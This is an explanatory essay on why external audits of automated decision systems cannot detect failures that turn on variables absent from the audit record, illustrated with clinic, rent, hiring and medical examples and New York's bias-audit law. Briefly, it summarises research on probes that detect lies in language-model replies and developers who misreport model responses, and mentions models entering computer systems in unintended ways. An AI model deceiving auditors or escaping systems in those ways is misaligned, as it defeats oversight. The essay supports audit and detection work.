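# Why external audits miss failures involving variables the audited system cannot represent

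## What audits examine and how a variable can be missing

Companies and public bodies use automated systems to screen job applicants, estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend, calculate benefit payments and answer medical questions. An external audit is an examination of such a system by people outside the organisation that builds or runs it. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, by the MIT computer scientists Cen and Alur, describes auditing as evaluating a system's properties, often against criteria set beforehand. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's claims about the product. Cen and Alur compare this with the American car industry, where one federal agency checks vehicles against safety rules and another checks the fuel economy that manufacturers advertise.

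An agency that doubts a car's stated fuel consumption can measure it on a test bench. An equivalent measurement is often hard to get for a system that makes decisions about people. The system can fail someone because it never received a relevant fact, and auditors usually work from the system's own files, so they may not have that fact either. Even a careful auditor can therefore pass the system.

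### Who audits, and with what access

Some auditors are hired by the organisation they audit, under a contract that fixes the scope. Others work for a regulator, a university or a newspaper, and the audited organisation has no say in hiring them. Cen and Alur call only the hired kind "external auditors" and the rest "third-party auditors", but both are outsiders, so their audits are all external in the broad sense. A few laws require companies to be audited. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires an audit every year by an independent organisation, and New York City has a bias audit law for hiring software. Researchers and journalists also carry out many audits without a legal mandate.

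Auditors differ in how much of a system they can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only choose inputs and observe the system's outputs. White-box access adds the internals, such as the code, the training data and the model's numerical weights, and grey-box access is somewhere in between. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, regulators have white-box or grey-box access, and outside researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access.

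Specialists disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur defend black-box audits as cheap, repeatable and possible without exposing trade secrets, but concede that they cannot reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. They also report the opposing view of Casper and colleagues (2024) that black-box queries are insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because the auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately or suggest remedies. This disagreement is about how much of the system an auditor can see, and it leaves open what to do about a fact that the system does not contain.

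Three methods recur in these audits. Disaggregated metrics are measures, such as error rates or selection rates, that the auditor computes separately for each group to see, for example, whether the system works worse for women than for men. In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes one input, holds the rest fixed and compares the outputs. Researchers used this method before the software existed. In a 2004 experiment that Cen and Alur describe, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names. In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a system behave badly, such as a wording that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison.

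### The audit record

The audit record is all the material the auditor analyses, whatever the method. It consists of inputs, outputs, recorded results, the attributes used to sort people into groups, and any model internals.

Recorded results need the most care. A system's target is the quantity its builders set it to predict or optimise, which may differ from what its users care about. A label is the recorded value of the target in a particular case, and developers train and score the system against labels. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that once a system is in use, true labels may arrive late or not at all.

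Suppose a clinic has a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The target is a missed appointment, and the label is the receptionist's entry, "attended" or "missed". The program gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk each, and 100 of them miss. The program is therefore well calibrated, meaning that predicted and observed rates agree. But 200 of the patients depend on an unreliable bus, and 60 of them miss their appointments, compared with 40 of the other 800. The actual rates are 30% for bus riders and 5% for everyone else, so the 10% prediction is wrong for both groups. An auditor who doesn't know who takes the bus sees 100 misses in 1,000, as predicted, and finds no error. Splitting the patients by sex would not reveal the error if bus riders are equally common among men and women.

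Dependence on the bus is an omitted variable, which means it affects whether the system's output is right or harmful, but the system has no input, category or target for it. The definition is limited to facts that affect the output in this way because every system leaves out almost everything. The clinic's program also has no field for eye colour, but that omission harms nobody.

Omitting a variable causes a different problem from the better-known disputes over fairness measures. One such dispute concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. A false positive is a person rated likely to reoffend who does not. The developer answered that the tool met a different standard, calibration across groups. Both sides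 relied on the same data but disagreed about which measure to apply. In the clinic, choosing a different measure would not add the missing information about the bus to the data.

### Four kinds of absence

The bus is missing in the simplest way, because it is not an input. The clinic's program has fields for age, distance and past attendance, but none for how the patient travels. Telling the receptionist about the problem doesn't help the patient, because the receptionist has nowhere to type it.

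A variable can also be lost as data enters the system, when averaging or a coarse category merges values that should stay separate. For example, an electricity company ranks homes for help in a heatwave by their average indoor temperature over the day, so a flat that stays at 27 degrees gets the same rank as one that swings between 17 and 37. This is harder to spot than a missing field because the field exists, has a sensible name, and holds a correct number for every home. An auditor could recover the difference from the hourly readings, but not from the daily averages alone.

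In other systems, the inputs are adequate but the target leaves out a variable that matters. The clinic's program might predict missed appointments perfectly, and the clinic could still do harm by giving likely absentees' slots to others, because nobody set the program to predict who would get sicker by waiting. Adding input fields would do little to fix this. A better accuracy score wouldn't help much either, because accuracy here measures only how well the predictions match recorded attendance.

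Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no fixed list of fields and can take in almost any fact that a person can put into words. But a fact about a user can still be missing from the text that the model receives. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a three-day fasting plan and does not mention that he injects insulin. The model may well have learned a great deal about insulin and fasting in training, but it has no information about this man's insulin use. The chatbot could ask him about it, whereas the clinic's program, with its fixed form, could not. An auditor who has thought of insulin can therefore test whether the chatbot asks. An auditor who only reads transcripts afterwards will find a request and a competent plan, with nothing to show that the man injects insulin.

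### Who has the missing fact

An audit can examine a variable that the audited system lacks if the auditor has data on it. For example, a hiring program may have no field for race, but an auditor can still survey the applicants, join their answers to the program's decisions and compute selection rates by race.

In the clinic, by contrast, neither the system nor the auditor has data on which patients came by bus. The auditor has only the attendance file, the program's predictions and perhaps the patients' ages and sexes.

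Sometimes the information exists but its holder withholds it from the auditor, as some laws allow. Cen and Alur note that California's consumer privacy act does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that the European Union's data protection regulation requires authorities' measures to be necessary and proportionate. Auditors working without the company's cooperation can expect even less information.

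Refusal and shared ignorance can both be described as a lack of access, but their remedies have little in common. A court order, a new statute or a better contract can get a withheld file to the auditor. None of these would help at the clinic, where no file exists. An auditor with full white-box access, including all the code and training records, would learn that the program has no field for transport. That is useful, but somebody would still have to ask patients whether they take the bus and how often they miss appointments because of it.

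An outsider can find it hard to tell which of the two is the case. If the receptionist keeps notes of phone calls, and some patients have rung to say that the bus did not come, then the clinic does have the information. It has not exactly refused to share it, since the auditor did not know to ask and nobody at the clinic knew that it mattered.

### When the gap defeats the audit

When a system omits a variable, an audit misses the resulting failure only if the audit record also lacks that variable and anything that varies with it closely enough to expose the failure. Compare the clinic with another where the buses run on time and every patient has a 10% chance of missing an appointment. Both leave a record of 1,000 predictions and 100 missed appointments, and no analysis can distinguish two situations that leave the same record.

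A record may inherit a gap only in part, because it can contain proxies, which are recorded variables that correlate with an unrecorded one and can stand in for it. Suppose 160 of the clinic's 200 bus riders live in one district, which has only 40 other patients on the list. At the same rates of absence as before, 50 of the district's 200 patients miss their appointments (25%), compared with 50 of the 800 patients elsewhere (about 6%). An auditor who splits the figures by district will find that a prediction of 10% is badly wrong there, even without knowing about the bus. But the auditor still doesn't know the cause and may settle on a false one, such as that people in that district are careless about their health. The 40 bus riders who live elsewhere remain hidden among 760 patients with no transport problem.

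Measuring the result separately can also give auditors information that the system's own records lack. When the harm lies outside the target, as with the patients who get sicker because they wait, hospital admissions data from another source would add evidence that attendance figures leave out. The auditor would not need to know beforehand which patients were at risk.

An auditor who has the omitted variable can still miss the failure because the sample is too small, the contract excludes the subject, or nobody thinks to split the data by that variable. Developers can also game the test, and Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars as an example. Larger samples, wider contracts and stricter testing are the familiar remedies for these common audit failures.

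### Six AI companies agree to hire outside auditors

Outside audits of the largest AI developers are about to become more common. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire, by 31 December 2026, an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement an accord that the companies' leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing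 their work.

Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's own controls are working. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, those controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), including risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. The list does not include whether a fasting plan was safe for the man who asked for it, although a company could choose to count that under alignment. Even then, the auditor would be checking the company's controls, quite possibly using the company's own monitoring data, with whatever gaps those data have. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that if major risks fall outside what the auditor agreed to examine, customers may take a favourable report as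 an endorsement of the whole system. The point is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in stricter rules for them.

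## When the audit record cannot reveal a failure

An audit of the clinic with the unreliable bus fails because a clinic without that problem could have left the same record. The same argument applies to any system with an omitted variable. Write X for the inputs that the system receives and U for the omitted variable. The argument has four premises:

1. The system's output depends only on X. Two people with the same X get the same output, whatever their U.
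2. Whether that output is right or harmful depends on U.
3. The auditor has only the audit record.
4. Two worlds are possible, one where the system works and one where it fails, and any given audit record is exactly as likely in one as in the other.

The auditor's verdict therefore cannot depend on which world is the real one. The inputs to any calculation the auditor makes have the same distribution in both worlds, so the results do too. This argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. The other three can all be true of an audit that succeeds, because U may have affected something in the record.

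### Ten thousand tenants

Suppose a city uses a program to predict which tenants will fall behind on their rent in the coming year, and offers a grant to anyone whose risk is above 20%. The program gives 10,000 tenants a risk of 10% each. In one possible world, the even world, every tenant's risk really is 10%. In another, the split world, a fifth of the tenants owe money to an unlicensed lender, and the city's files have no field for such debts. These 2,000 debtors each have a 42% risk, and the other 8,000 tenants each have a 2% risk. Debtors make up a fifth of every group the city records, including each sex, age band and district.

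The expected number of tenants in arrears is 1,000 in both worlds, with 840 debtors and 160 others in the split world, so the predictions are calibrated in both. Group rates match as well. If 5,000 of the tenants are women, the split world has 1,000 women with the debt, of whom 420 fall behind, and 4,000 without it, of whom 80 do. That is 10% of the women, as in the even world. The same calculation gives 10% for women under 30 in a single district.

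In the even world, the city is right to give no grants, because nobody's risk is above 20%. In the split world it also gives none, but 2,000 people should get one. Those people account for 840 of the 1,000 expected cases of arrears.

More data of the same kind would not help. With ten million tenants, the rates would only be closer to 10% in both worlds. Examining the program's code and weights would not help either, since the city runs the same program in both. However, the match is exact only if each tenant has a one-in-five chance of being a debtor regardless of what else the city has recorded about them. Real hidden groups are rarely this independent of the recorded data.

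*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) gives a lower bound on an auditor's error rate when a safe system and a harmful one produce identical records. The paper is about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and the checks that developers run before updating them. It presents the underlying principle as standard statistics. Suppose an auditor can pass a system, fail it or decline to judge, with probabilities p, q and r. Because the records are identical, these probabilities are the same in both worlds, so p is the chance of wrongly passing the harmful system and q is the chance of wrongly failing the safe one. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of the two errors is at least (1 − r)/2. An auditor who declines 20% of the time therefore has an error rate of at least 40% in one of the worlds. Only declining more often lowers this minimum, and an auditor who always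 declines is never wrong but gives the city nothing to act on.

To show this in running software, Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, one safe and one harmful, and ran each pair through 50 rounds of updates. All 13,600 inputs to the auditing rules matched byte for byte within their pairs, and each of nine rules made the same decisions for the safe deployments as for the harmful ones. The researchers built the pairs to match, so the experiment confirms the logic but cannot show how often real audits face such a pair.

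They then gave a monitoring program fresh reports of harm, each labelled with the affected person's group. With 20,000 attempted observations per deployment, the monitor met their standard for correct decisions on all 272 safe and all 272 harmful deployments. It did much worse in a separate test that varied the size of the affected group, the distance between its harm rate and the permitted limit, and the share of outcomes that anyone observed. Only four of the 18 combinations gave reliable decisions within 20,000 attempts. The group labels are necessary because fresh reports of arrears in the split world would again give a rate of 10% if they didn't record who has the debt. The monitor also needs its list of groups in advance and cannot detect a group missing from that list.

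### Traces of the missing variable

Suppose now that the rent office records whether a tenant has ever asked to move the payment date, and that 90% of the tenants with hidden debt have asked and 90% of the others have not. In the split world, an auditor who separates tenants by this column gets the following results.

| | Tenants | Debtors among them | Expected arrears | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
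| Asked to move the date | 2,600 | 1,800 | 772 | 29.7% |
| Never asked | 7,400 | 200 | 228 | 3.1% |

In the even world both rates would be 10%. The fourth premise is now false and the audit succeeds, though, like the clinic's figures by district, it does not reveal everyone affected.

Weaker proxies help less. A column that agreed with the debt in 60% of cases would split the rates into 12.9% and 7.7%. Across 10,000 tenants, that gap is far too large to be chance, but an auditor testing a random sample of 500 at the usual 5% significance level would miss it about half the time.

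Strong proxies are also likely to be scarce among the system's own inputs. A developer who had the payment-date column would probably have trained the program on it, and the program would then not have given every tenant the same 10%. An auditor is more likely to find a strong proxy in data the program never used, such as group attributes or a file that another department keeps.

An auditor can detect a hidden variable without any proxy if the record contains more than one result for the same people. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) explain this with coins in *Experts Don't Cheat*. A calibrated program might predict heads with a probability of 50% because the coin is fair, or because the program cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. One toss of each coin cannot distinguish these cases, but two tosses can, because a biased coin is more likely than a fair one to land the same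 way twice.

The same holds for the tenants if the city follows them for two years. In the even world, 1% of them, or 100 people, should fall behind in both years. In the split world, 356 people should, of whom 353 are debtors. Johnson and colleagues calculate the variance of the true risks behind a single prediction by multiplying the chance of the event by how much the chance of a repeat exceeds that original chance. Of the 1,000 tenants who fall behind in the first year of the split world, 35.6% do so again, so the variance is 0.1 × (0.356 − 0.1) = 0.0256. Its square root is 0.16, which means that true risks typically lie about 16 percentage points from the predicted 10%. In the even world, the variance is zero.

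The method assumes that each person's two results are independent and that their risk stays the same. This is reasonable for the ambiguous pictures on which the researchers tested it, where a second person can label the same picture. It is less safe for rent, because a tenant who falls behind once may borrow to catch up and so become more likely to fall behind again, which would look like a hidden group. The method also can't be used for events such as death, which happen only once per person.

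*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of blindness in an audit. Blindness is structural if no function of the available signals could detect the failure, and incidental if an available measurement would detect it but nobody has used it. In the split world, the blindness is structural if there is no payment-date column, and someone has to collect a new kind of data to fix it. If the column is on file but nobody has looked at it, the blindness is incidental and could be fixed in an afternoon. An auditor cannot tell from clean results alone which kind applies.

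### Cases that look alike to a class of models

Auditors often search a large record with statistical models. A model may fail to separate cases that differ in the data, simply because models of that type cannot pick up the difference. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, define this situation precisely. Let F be a class of models, Y the outcome and S a set of inputs. The set is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in F,

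|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together, and zero when there is no linear relation between them. So the definition requires that, within S, no model's predictions have more than a slight linear relation to the outcomes, where α sets the limit. In both tenant worlds the covariance is zero for every model, because nothing the city records is related to who falls behind. With a real dataset and a limited class of models, the covariance can be close to zero even when the inputs contain the information needed to predict the outcome.

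Alur and colleagues found a case of this in chest X-rays. They compared eight leading programs from a public competition with three radiologists at diagnosing atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, on 500 X-rays. The majority view of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists and the programs performed about equally well. But all eight programs called the same 148 X-rays (29.6%) positive, so within that set they caught every case of atelectasis and cleared none of the patients without it. On the same set, the three radiologists correctly cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the patients without atelectasis, while recognising 84.0%, 72.6% and 93.4% of the cases.

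These percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The programs therefore each got 106 answers right, and the radiologists got 107, 97 and 107. The radiologists were hardly more accurate on this set, but their answers gave information about the patient's condition because they varied with it, whereas the programs gave every patient the same answer.

The radiologists and the programs had only the X-ray to go on, so no variable was missing from the input. The limit was in these eight programs, and a better program might remove it. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from the case where different patients have identical inputs, which no program can overcome. Their example is a nine-input score that hospitals use for patients with acute bleeding in the gut. Grouping 2,893 emergency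 patients by identical values on all nine inputs gave 669 groups. No function of those inputs can detect any differences in risk within a group, though the physicians who examined the patients may well have noticed them.

When an auditor finds no error using one family of models, that result therefore depends on the family as well as on the system. An auditor who tries a different family, or asks a radiologist, can still find a failure that the record contains. In the split world, neither step would reveal the failure unless somebody asked about debts.

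### More access, more queries, larger tools

Auditors usually ask for more access to a system's internals, and companies usually resist. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much such access helps compared with two other resources, data and compute. They define data as the number of queries the auditor can put to the model, and compute as the size of the probe, a neural network that the auditor trains to carry out the audit. Access ranges from the model's final output, through the numerical scores behind it, to its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. They varied all three together on three audit tasks and ran every combination 64 times.

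| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and probe size |
| Detect a developer who reports the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 | 500 to 100,000 | Access, including the layer nearest the input |
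| Detect lies in a language model's replies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

A larger probe cut the average error in estimating the gap between groups by 0.02 to 0.10, where the gap itself can range from 0 to 1. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor can estimate averages better with more queries.

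The measure for the other two tasks is the probability that the probe ranks a random dishonest response above a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a developer swapped responses, a probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

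For lies, adding one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and one layer. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Probes did far worse on kinds of lie absent from their training, averaging 0.67 even with full access and the most data.

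Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another, but none of the three resources, as they define them, could supply a missing variable. Another query returns another output that depends only on X. The hidden layers are also calculated from X, and a larger probe uses the same information. If a man who injects insulin asks a chatbot for a fasting plan, the hidden layers won't reveal his insulin use, however many the auditor examines, unless his wording hinted at it.

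In the lie-detection task's training examples, each conversation began with an instruction to answer truthfully or to deceive. The researchers withheld that instruction from the probe, but the model had received it, so its hidden layers could carry traces of it. Access can thus reveal information that the system has and the auditor lacks, but it cannot reveal the insulin or the unlicensed lender, because neither the system nor the auditor has that information.

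Goyal and colleagues note that others could extend their framework to documentation, deployment logs and training data, which are better candidates for revealing such a failure. A log might include a caseworker's note about a tenant's debts, and the training data might contain a column that the developer dropped. But these sources help only if someone recorded the fact. The experiments are also limited, because two of the three tasks used small classifiers and artificial data, and the third used benchmark transcripts.

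### Bounds on what the missing variable could do

When no trace of U can be found, an auditor can still work out how much difference U could make. The city recorded 1,000 cases of arrears among 10,000 tenants. Any hidden group of 2,000 tenants must therefore have an arrears rate between 0% and 50%, since it could contain anywhere from none to all of the cases. That range is correct but too wide to be very useful, and to narrow it the auditor has to assume something about U. If the auditor assumes that no hidden fact more than triples a tenant's risk, the hidden group could have a risk of at most 21%, against 7% for everyone else. This range is far more useful, but it is wrong in the split world, where the debtors' risk is 42%.

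Statisticians call the wide range a bound. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary the assumption to see how the conclusion changes. Two studies show how this works with real decisions made by people, and the same reasoning applies to software.

Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, studied who received Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, using a database of over seven million confirmed cases. They wanted to know how the share of patients who received the drug, among those who would die without it, differed between racial groups. But doctors act on facts that never reach the database, and nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

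Data from before the drug existed show how often patients of each kind died untreated. If such data imply that 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 50, then at most 10 of the treated would have lived anyway. So between 40 and 50 of the 90 received the drug, a share of 44% to 56%, whatever the doctors knew.

Deaths from COVID-19 were much rarer than that. If 10 patients in 1,000 would die and doctors treat 100, the treated patients might include all 10 or none of them. The bounds then run from 0% to 100%. Byun and colleagues also got bounds that excluded nothing when they put no limit on the hidden facts.

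They therefore introduced a limit, γ (gamma). Among patients who look the same in the database, the chance of treatment for those who would survive without the drug, divided by the chance for those who would die without it, must lie between 1/γ and γ. At γ = 1, doctors' unrecorded knowledge makes no difference to who gets treated. For all values up to 1.11, the possible treatment rates for Black patients were entirely below those for White patients. The gap between Black and Asian patients persisted up to γ = 1.21.

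To judge whether 1.11 is large, the researchers removed diabetes from the recorded facts and found that it affected treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. A hidden fact would therefore have to affect treatment more than diabetes does to explain the gap between Black and White patients. The margin is thin, however, because two hidden facts as strong as diabetes could together reach 1.19, which would be enough to explain that gap, though not the one found for Asian patients. The method also assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics had the same risk of death before and after the drug arrived. This is a strong assumption in a pandemic, when new variants and vaccines kept changing the risk. The method further assumes that, within each racial group, the recorded characteristics of the patients who would die untreated stayed the same.

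*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) examined 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked, or patted down for weapons, 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. A difference in the risk of carrying a weapon might justify this, so the researchers estimated each person's risk from what officers had recorded before the frisk. Among people with equal estimated risk, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about twice the odds of being frisked that white pedestrians had.

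An officer may also react to something that never gets onto the form, such as the exact words of an answer. Jung and colleagues modeled this as a single hidden fact that is either present or absent. They assumed that it at most triples the odds of a frisk and the odds that a search finds a weapon, and that its effects are the same size for everyone who has it. They let it be as common or rare as needed in each racial group. Across all the values they tried, officers still frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than white people of equal risk.

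The researchers tested the limit of three on an artificial population, modelled on the police data, whose true disparity they knew. They ran the analysis without 20 recorded circumstances of the stop, including "fits description", and the resulting range covered the true value. Even the unadjusted estimate barely moved, because a hidden fact must be common and related to all three of risk, frisks and race to distort the comparison much. This is good evidence about hidden facts that resemble those on the form, but weaker evidence about facts the form's designers never thought of.

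Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding*, place the limit on outcomes instead of decisions. In lending, a bank sees repayments only from the people it approved, so the auditor assumes a maximum difference in default rates between approved and rejected applicants with similar recorded characteristics. This assumption yields ranges for a credit score's accuracy, its calibration and its disparities between groups. When they applied the method to a real credit-scoring task, changing the assumed maximum substantively changed their evaluation of the disparities. An auditor can sometimes derive the maximum from a chance factor that affected decisions but not applicants' ability to repay, such as which loan officer was on duty. Otherwise, it has to come from someone who knows more about the rejected applicants than the bank's files contain.

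## Comparing selection rates and error rates across groups

Most audits of hiring software compare how often the software selects people from each recorded group, such as men and women. Few try to calculate how a fact missing from the data could affect the results.

Suppose a delivery firm's screening program considers 200 men and 200 women, and sends 100 of the men and 84 of the women to a recruiter. The selection rates are 50% and 42%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so the women's ratio is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. The firm is just above that threshold, but would have fallen below it, with a ratio of 0.70, if the program had selected only 70 women. A ratio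 below 0.8 does not prove discrimination in law. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

Small numbers can produce a low ratio by chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore also require the gap to be statistically significant. Their test divides the gap between two selection rates, s₁ and s₂, by the variation to expect from chance:

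z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate of the two groups together. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the usual 5% level. With 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women selected, z is 3.0. With 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio of the selection rates is still 0.70, but z is only 0.96, so the gap could easily be chance. A small group can therefore be selected at a lower rate for years before any single employer's figures show a significant gap.

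### Error rates and the label

Auditors compare error rates to check whether the program chose the right people, which selection rates don't show. Error rates require a trustworthy label as well as a group attribute.

Suppose the delivery firm employs 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each do the job well. A supervisor rates all 50 of the good men as good workers, but only 30 of the good women. A program that recommends exactly the people the supervisor rated as good makes no errors in either group when the auditor scores it against those ratings, but it passes over 20 of the 50 good women, an error rate of 40%. Splitting the results by sex doesn't reveal this, because the women's ratings are themselves wrong. An American health program had a similar fault because it used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were.

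The people a program turned down often have no label. An employer doesn't find out how well a rejected applicant would have worked, and a bank sees repayments only from the borrowers it approved. Audits of hiring software therefore tend to rely on selection rates, which need no label but don't show whether the program picks good workers from any group.

### New York's bias audits

New York City requires such comparisons by law. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless they ensure that a bias audit was done and give the required notices. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. An independent auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no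 minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 0.25. The paper argues that an earlier draft of the law, which compared average scores, had the same weakness. It reports that both measures could miss bias in data from a real recruitment process.

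In this example the auditor has the scores and could calculate the ratio at another cut-off. The law's choice of attributes is harder to work around. The law requires no figures on disability, age or pregnancy, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit reported only on the groups the law required. They cite Groves and colleagues, who concluded from public comments on the law that industry lobbying had helped keep such attributes out. A program could reject every applicant whose disability means they need extra time on a test and still produce good ratios, if such applicants were equally common in every recorded group.

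An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this lets auditors omit some of the people the law was meant to protect. Gerchick and colleagues found that the missing ratios were often those for Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. It is statistically sensible to leave out a ratio based on six people, but the audit then contains no result for them.

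Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for the published audits, because the city keeps no central list. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. The audits did find disparities among the recorded groups, and 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of those low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

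Some figures had little to do with real applicants. The law permits "test data" when there are too few real cases, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one audit, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores. Other auditors pooled data from employers who used the same tool, as the law allows, so an employer could post an audit with few or none of its own applicants.

### Applicants with no recorded group

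In 83% of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants. A few audits lacked it for most of the people the tool had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the people with missing data could change each published ratio.

At the delivery firm, 84 of 200 women passed. Suppose the program also assessed 100 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 100 were women, the women's selection rate would be 84/300, or 28%, if none of them passed, and 184/300, or 61%, if all of them did. In general, when a group has *a* recorded applicants, *s* of whom passed, and *x* more people have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). The method holds the men's rate fixed at 50%, so the impact ratio lies between 0.56 and 1.23. The published ratio of 0.84 is therefore compatible with either severe discrimination against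 women or a clear advantage for them.

When the researchers did this for the audits that gave the number of people with missing demographic data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since these people are unlikely to all belong to one group. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else. The true share could differ from both figures, because people who decline to state their race may not resemble those who state it. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed" when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

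Employers could narrow these ranges without asking anybody's race or sex. They know how many of the applicants with no recorded group passed, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits publish the selection rate for these applicants. If 45 of the delivery firm's 100 unrecorded applicants passed, and the men's rate is again fixed at 50%, the women's ratio would lie between 0.66 and 1.05. To narrow the range further, the firm would have to ask the applicants. It at least knows to ask about sex and race, whereas the city with the indebted tenants did not know that debts to an unlicensed lender mattered.

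### Two audits of pymetrics

The company pymetrics screened job applicants by their performance in online games, and it cooperated with an outside audit before New York required one. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson and colleagues (2021) inspected seven of its models in a study that the company funded. They found that the training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact, and they passed the company on gender and ethnicity. They also stated the limits of what they had examined. Their finding was narrower than a judgment that the models were fair, and they could not observe what happened once the models were screening real applicants.

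Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80 and agrees with an analysis that the company's researchers had published.

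But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. An invented example with two jobs shows why this matters.

| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Office job | 100 of 200 (50%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 220 of 400 (55%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.91 |

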